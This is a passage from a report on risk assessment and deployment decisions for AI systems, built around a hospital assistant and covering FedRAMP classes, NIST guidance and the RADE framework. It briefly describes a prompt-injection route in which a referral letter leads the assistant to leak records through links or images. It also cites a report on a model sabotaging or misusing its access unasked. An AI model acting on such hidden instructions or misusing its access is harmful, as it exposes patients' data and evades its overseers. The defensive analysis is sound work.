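The remaining option is declassification, which means deliberately releasing information despite its label. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release to one use and fixes the sender, recipient and exact content in advance. For example, a doctor could release one discharge letter to one family doctor without making the whole record public. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer that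 a person approve each action, which is also the safer choice for patient records.

### Measures that suit the hospital

The hospital's assistant only searches and answers, so its most important protection is a permission filter in the database that checks both the user's role and their connection to the patient. Especially sensitive records, such as those of the HIV clinic, should be kept in a separate store. The hospital can remove addresses and other details that an answer doesn't need, but it can't rely on redaction to protect diagnoses and allergies, because staff need them in the answers.

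The hospital should also prevent the assistant's answers from containing outside links or loading images from outside sites. This would close the route in the referral-letter scenario without software having to recognise every malicious letter. Full information-flow control would probably block too much work to be worthwhile at this stage. If the assistant can later send emails or change rotas, the hospital should add both refusal rules and have a person review the actions they block.

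To test these measures, assessors can extend the porter test, with its invented records, to every store and to several accounts. They should include records that the user may read but the AI may not process, because Copilot failed on such records in 2026. They can also move a test nurse to another ward and time how long she can still access her old patients' records. They should also switch off the permission service and ask for a record. If the assistant still returns it, the filter fails open, and an ordinary outage could expose every patient's file. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to promptly report any fault that makes the assistant ignore a label.

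## How the results decide whether and how a model is deployed

Once the assessors have estimated the residual risk, someone has to decide whether and how to deploy the model. A plain yes or no is rarely the best decision, because the organisation can usually change the deployment until that risk is acceptable.

### The possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | What can still go wrong |
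|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No affordable measure brings the risk within the tolerance | Staff may paste the same data into a public chatbot |
| Limit the data levels allowed | Most of the benefit comes from less sensitive data | Permitted documents can reveal more together than separately |
| Change the hosting | The main problem is that data leave the organisation | A model the organisation can run itself may be weaker, and insiders can still misuse it |
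| Require human approval | The reviewer has the time and knowledge to catch an error | Reviewers get tired, and they can't undo a disclosure |
| Restrict tools | The harm depends on an action, such as sending an email | The model can still give wrong answers or reveal data to its user |
| Deploy with monitoring | Errors show up quickly and the organisation can reverse them | Monitoring finds most harm after it has happened |
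| Accept the risk | The remaining harm is small, or preventing it would cost more than it saves | The people who would suffer may not have agreed to the risk |

Most decisions combine several of these measures. The organisation should choose them according to which step of a scenario each one removes. Human approval, for example, can stop a wrong rota change, but it cannot keep a porter from reading a diagnosis on his own screen.

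Human approval is also easy to overrate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) cites earlier research in which both experts and novices relied too much on automated suggestions. An organisation that uses human approval should also test its reviewers by inserting known errors into the material they review and counting how many they catch.

### Who signs, and what the record contains

In the US government, a senior "authorising official" accepts the risk on behalf of the agency. Other organisations can copy the principle that whoever accepts the risk should have the power to stop the system and should answer for any harm it causes. That rules out the vendor and usually the manager of the AI project, whose success depends on a launch.

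The signatory shouldn't set the tolerance alone. Abbas and colleagues point out that an operator benefits from lenient limits on failure and low estimates of harm, since both make more deployments look acceptable. They suggest that regulators, independent experts or the people who bear the risk help set these figures, and that the operator at least publish the figures and explain them.

The written record should let a later reader work out whether the decision still applies. It needs to contain:

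- the model version, settings, document stores, tools and permissions that the assessors examined
- the data levels that may enter the system, and any data it excludes
- the test results, with the number of attempts and the failures
- the residual risks and who would suffer from them
- the tolerance that the organisation set beforehand, and the reason for any departure from it
- each condition, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible
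- the signatory, the date, the expiry date and the events that would end the approval early

### From data level to authorisation in the US government

A federal agency begins with the FIPS 199 ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three becomes the impact level of the whole system, so the hospital's assistant would be high-impact. The level determines the minimum set of controls, called a baseline, from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. These include access control, staff training and audit logs, and higher levels require more controls. The agency puts the controls in place and has them assessed. An official then decides whether to grant an Authorization to Operate.

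Agencies mostly buy large models as cloud services and rarely run them on their own computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services centrally so that agencies can reuse its evidence instead of each examining the same service from the beginning.

In 2026 FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high levels with four certification classes. Providers on its new "20x" route must now show measured results, called Key Security Indicators, instead of describing their security in prose (FedRAMP, 2026).

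| Class | Former level | Independent assessment | Automated checks per indicator | History of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | At least 1 recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 required | 6 months |
| D | High | Required | At least 4 required | 18 months |

A Class A applicant can rely mostly on a recent outside audit of another kind. For the other classes, the independent assessment must be no more than three months old, and a new service without enough history must show that it is set up to start collecting that history. According to ExecutiveGov, Class B is for light or small-scale services that agencies may not use for essential work. Class C is for common services that a whole agency might use or that support important government work.

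Perplexity, which makes a search engine that answers questions, was the first AI company to complete the full process. It gained a Class C certification in the autumn of 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the earlier pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification. Anthropic was among the providers of nearly 100 products that had started the process. Nobody had a Class D certification by this route. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027.

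An agency with high-impact data therefore has to look for a service that qualified through the older route, called Rev5, or wait. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

A certification doesn't give an agency permission to use the service. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency must still complete its own authorisation for any system that relies on a certified service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk for every agency at once. FedRAMP adopted the word "certification" partly for this reason, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) also explains. The switch from levels to classes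 has a similar purpose, since the impact level belongs to the agency's system and depends on its data, while the class describes how much assurance the provider offers.

The new rules also leave more of the data classification to the agency. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data are sensitive. Instead, providers document where they use government-approved encryption. Each agency then works out whether that covers the data it intends to put in, which it can't do properly if it has never labelled its data.

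The certification also leaves a gap for large models. The seven indicators required for Class A cover matters such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and managing accounts. An agency can learn a lot from them about the computers that run the model, but almost nothing about whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in a letter or whether the agency's own document store checks permissions.

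### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is working on two documents that could fill this gap, and neither was final in late 2026.

The broader document, NIST's Cyber AI Profile, adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST organised the preliminary draft around three subjects: securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and the profile's page still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

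The other project would be more useful to somebody choosing controls. A control overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans overlays for five cases: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The hospital's assistant falls under the first. But only the predictive AI overlay has even a detailed outline, which NIST released for comment in January in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026).

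The odd title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so anyone looking for its guidance has to search for both terms.

Until the overlays are published, each agency has to decide for itself how a general control applies to a model. "Access enforcement", for example, could reasonably mean either checking who may log in to the assistant or checking every passage before retrieval, but only checking passages would stop the porter.

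### Rules on which data may enter which tool

An organisation with thousands of staff needs a short rule that links its data sensitivity levels to its approved tools, because it can't carry out an assessment every time somebody opens a chatbot.

Harvard University sorts its information into five levels, from public data at level 1 to the most dangerous secrets at level 5. Under its 2023 guidelines, staff and students may not enter anything at level 2 or above into publicly available AI tools, including unpublished research, personnel files, student records and medical information. Harvard also built an "AI Sandbox" and approved it for data up to level 3. The sandbox gives access to several commercial models under contracts that prohibit the vendors from training on the prompts.

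The same model can therefore be forbidden for a document when used through one service and allowed through another, because the contract and hosting differ. The rule is easy to remember, but it depends on staff knowing the classification level of what they are about to paste. A lecturer may never have considered that a spreadsheet of exam marks has a level. Such a rule also protects only confidentiality, not integrity.

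### Autonomy and impact

Data rules don't settle how much a model should do by itself. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose a matrix for this, written for companies that design complex products such as cars. One side gives the model's autonomy:

- Level 0, assisted: the model improves what the user has written.
- Level 1, guided: it makes suggestions, and the user approves each one.
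- Level 2, supervised: it does a task by itself while people watch and intervene if necessary.
- Level 3, fully automated: people use the output without checking it.

The other side gives the impact of a wrong output. Low impact means the consequences are minimal or reversible. Medium impact means an error can pass into later work. High impact means the model directly affects the design or behaviour of a system, or the use of sensitive data.

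The combination gives one of four risk levels, each with its own requirements. A minimal-risk application can be deployed under ordinary quality management. A low-risk application needs continuous monitoring. A medium-risk application needs explicit validation before deployment and a person to confirm the results. A high-risk application needs comprehensive validation, a fallback if the model fails, and a structured assurance process like the ones engineers use for safety-critical machines.

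Otten and colleagues work through two examples. The first is a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording. It is at autonomy level 1, because an engineer approves every change, and its impact is medium, so it is low risk. The second is a model that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to their situation. Its impact and risk are both high.

In the paper, the legal tool is at autonomy level 3 even though a person reads every answer, because the users can't tell whether the answer is right. An organisation can't lower a system's autonomy just by having someone read its output. A pharmacist who reads a dose from the hospital's assistant may spot a mistake, but a newly arrived agency nurse may not, so for her the assistant is close to fully automated.

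The matrix is a good way to decide how much checking a task needs, but it is weaker on security and a poor way to decide who should have access. It leaves out likelihood and treats the number of users as separate from the system. More importantly, the harm from some attacks depends little on the system's autonomy. The hospital's assistant only answers questions, so it would probably count as guided, but if a porter uses it to obtain his neighbour's diagnosis, all the harm is done as soon as he reads it.

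The only evidence for the matrix is the two examples, which its developers chose and scored themselves. Nobody has tested whether two assessors would put the same application in the same cell, or whether companies that use the matrix have fewer accidents. Otten and colleagues accept that the framework still needs validation.

### A different route for each request

Abbas and colleagues argue that an organisation shouldn't choose one model and one level of checking for everything. They think it should assess the policy that decides whether a small or large model answers each request, whether the system looks for documents first, and when a person takes over. Rewording a memo and carrying out a payment need very different treatment, although both requests arrive as text.

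They compare policies with a measure called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, or RADE. The average cost of a request is

C = C(model) + C(retries) + C(human review) + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability of a failure of type *k* and *L*ₖ is the damage it does in money. If U is the average value of the work completed correctly, then

RADE = U − λC

Here λ converts costs into the units of U, and is 1 if both are in money.

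They subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost can favour a nearly useless system. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20 per cent of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, and another answers 90 per cent correctly at 10 cents per request. Value divided by cost gives 20 for the first and 9 for the second. Value minus cost gives $0.19 and $0.80 per request, which favours the second system, the one operators would choose.

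If nobody can justify a price for a harm, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, the organisation leaves it out of this sum and sets a maximum probability for it instead. It also limits response time, computing resources and how much private data may leave the permitted boundary. It rejects any policy that breaks a limit, however much money the policy would save. The expected-loss calculation for the hospital's scenarios had no such limits, so a large enough saving could in principle have outweighed the harm of a leaked diagnosis.

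The limits are very hard to verify. If the hospital's 2,000 staff each asked ten questions a day, the assistant would answer about 7.3 million questions a year. To average no more than one severe disclosure a year, the hospital would need to keep the chance of one below about one in 7.3 million per question. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 22 million attempts without a leak, so the hospital has to rely mostly on the permission filter for assurance.

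Routing can also reduce errors if the system estimates how uncertain it is about each request and answers only when the uncertainty is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the share of requests it answers, which Abbas and colleagues call coverage. The error rate among those answers should also fall, and if it doesn't, the uncertainty score is useless for routing. Suppose the hospital found that its assistant made errors in 2 per cent of answers at full coverage and 0.3 per cent at 70 per cent coverage. It could then decide whether the improvement was worth sending three questions in ten to a person.

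Abbas and colleagues recommend that a clinical assistant running inside a hospital have a narrow scope, show the dates of its evidence, and often decline to answer and refer the question to a clinician. They warn that switching to local hosting protects privacy but can leave the model with outdated documents, so the main danger becomes wrong advice rather than disclosure.

RADE has not been tested experimentally. Its developers describe it as conceptual and say that its routers, uncertainty scores and checks can all fail when requests differ from those used in testing. I would not expect two organisations to agree on λ or the limits. For now, the framework's practical value is that it makes an organisation record these judgements where others can challenge them.

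### Developers deciding whether to release a model

Data sensitivity matters much less when a developer decides whether and how to deploy a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. A model trained entirely on public text could still help somebody build a biological weapon. Frontier developers therefore define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test each new model against them, and require stronger protection once a model reaches a threshold.

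After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The company released it anyway in May 2025, but with stricter filters on these subjects and better protection against theft of the weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 examines the danger that the model might misuse its access inside an organisation without anyone asking it to. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible", based on evidence about the model's goals, its limited ability to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, and the company's monitoring. The developer was assessing its own product, and a later model with greater abilities needs a new assessment.

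For a hospital, such a report covers only the model, so it can't replace an assessment of the hospital's own assistant.

The European Union has made part of this law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Separate duties for AI in regulated medical devices start later. China's filing process, by contrast, depends mainly on tests of the text generated by services offered to the public.

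### When to assess again

An approval covers the system that the assessors examined. The table shows which parts of the work a change should reopen.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or new hidden instructions | Attack tests, legitimate requests and checks of factual answers |
| New data source | Labels, combinations with existing data, and permission tests |
| New tool or permission | Scenarios, then tests of every action the tool allows |
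| New group of users | Estimates of attempts and harm, and permission tests for the new accounts |
| New host, subcontractor or retention period | Inventory and contract |
| Incident or newly published attack | The scenarios it affects |
| Expiry date | A review of everything, even if nothing seems to have changed |

A new model version is the easiest of these to miss because the product can keep its name. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorisation (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). One of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier. An agency that had approved the product by name could have had staff using a model it had never tested.

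FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to sort their significant changes by type, and each type has its own rules. A change of certification class always needs a new assessment. For any other change, the provider decides first whether it is routine and recurring, then whether it is "transformative", and treats whatever is left as "adaptive". Because the provider makes these decisions, a customer should write its own definition into the contract. For the hospital, a new model should never count as routine.

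Retesting everything after each update would be slow. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple first check, which compares what two versions do with the same requests:

D = P[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. If the hospital kept 500 standard requests and the outcome changed for 20 of them, D would be 4 per cent, and staff would read those 20, some of which might be improvements. The hospital also has to compare the contents of the answers, because a D of zero doesn't prove that the new version is safe. Both versions could answer a question about methotrexate while only the new one gets the dose wrong.

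Monitoring between assessments works well for events that leave a clear trace. Software can check every entry in an access log and report any record that reached an account without permission. It can also detect a sudden rise in refusals or in questions from one user. Monitoring is much worse at finding rare mistakes in ordinary prose. Suppose one answer in 10,000 reveals something it shouldn't, staff ask 20,000 questions a day, and reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers a day. Over 30 days there would be about 60 leaks, and the reviewers would have only a 45 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

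### The hospital's decision

Suppose the hospital set three limits before testing. No account may obtain a record that its user isn't allowed to see. The assistant must not give a wrong dose in any of 300 test questions. The plausible expected loss from stolen diagnoses must not exceed $100,000 a year.

In the first round, the porter's attack succeeded in 9 of 300 attempts. The hospital then moved the permission filter into the database, and none of 300 new attempts succeeded. The true rate could still be 1 per cent, which on the hospital's earlier estimates would mean a loss of $100,000 a year, exactly at the limit. In separate tests of the filter, no forbidden record reached the model from any store or any type of account. With outside images and links blocked, the referral-letter attack could no longer send data out.

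The model did worse on the dose test, getting four of the 300 answers wrong although every leaflet was correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be about 3 per cent. Even at the measured rate, staff who asked 100 such questions a day would get more than one wrong dose daily. Asking nurses to check each answer isn't enough, because busy nurses ask the model to avoid looking the dose up.

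Given these results, refusing the whole project would mean losing a useful tool because of one function. Approving it for all 2,000 staff would make every patient's privacy depend on a filter that has been tested for only a few weeks. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would keep prompts away from the vendor, but it wouldn't correct the doses, and the hospital would have to maintain the system itself.

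The better decision is to split the assistant. All staff get a version with leaflets and rotas, in which each person can see only their own department's rota, so that nobody can use it to find out when the pharmacist is alone. A second version, which can also search patient records, goes to 200 doctors and nurses on four wards for three months. The chief executive signs, after written advice from the head of information security, the data protection officer and the chief pharmacist. The conditions are these:

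- For any question about a dose, the software shows the approved leaflet passage word for word, with its date, and the model writes nothing. The chief pharmacist retests this before launch.
- The HIV clinic's records stay out of the assistant.
- The assistant gets no email, rota-editing or ordering tools.
- The vendor may not train on prompts, answers, logs or test questions. It deletes logs after 30 days, reports any failure to respect a label, and gives notice before changing the model. The old version stays in use until the hospital has tested the new one.
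- The information security team checks every retrieval in the access log daily, and a doctor reviews each use of the emergency override.
- One confirmed disclosure of a record to somebody without permission suspends the records version until the team has found the cause.
- The approval lapses after three months unless the chief executive signs again.

The dose condition matters most because it removes a failure that the tests found. Some risks remain. A nurse can misuse records she is entitled to read, the vendor's staff could break the contract, and the model may summarise a patient's history badly. The hospital accepts these risks for the pilot because the first two already exist in its present records system, and the hospital should notice bad summaries while only four wards depend on the model.

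### Whether assessments change decisions

Critics charge that assessments like this become paperwork that people fill in after everyone has decided to go ahead. FedRAMP has supplied some of the best evidence for this. Providers used to list their known weaknesses in a plan with dates for fixing them. FedRAMP replaced those plans with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses" because providers mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time. It also found that "continuous monitoring" had come to mean little more than scanning for vulnerabilities, and it replaced the system security plan because what a provider planned mattered less than what it had done.

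There is some evidence on the other side. In the summer of 2026, FedRAMP emailed the security contacts of its certified services to test whether they would respond. The providers of 652 services did. Ten services failed the test despite repeated messages, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications. The check had consequences, but answering an email is a very low standard and doesn't show whether a service is secure. Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 is a more substantial case because the tests changed the conditions of the release, although they didn't prevent it.

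Better evidence would come from comparing organisations' plans before an assessment with what they did afterwards, and then counting the incidents. According to Will, FedRAMP acknowledges that it lacks even the data to show how widely agencies have used the services it certified in the pilot.

An organisation can collect this evidence with little effort if, before testing starts, the person who will sign off on deployment writes down the decision they expect to make and the results that would change their mind. In the hospital's case, the chief executive might have written "approve for everyone, unless records leak". Anyone could then have compared this with the final decision and seen that the assessment changed the number of users, the data and the handling of doses. If the expected and final decisions are identical in ten assessments in a row, the organisation either has unusually good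 judgement or is not using the results to decide.
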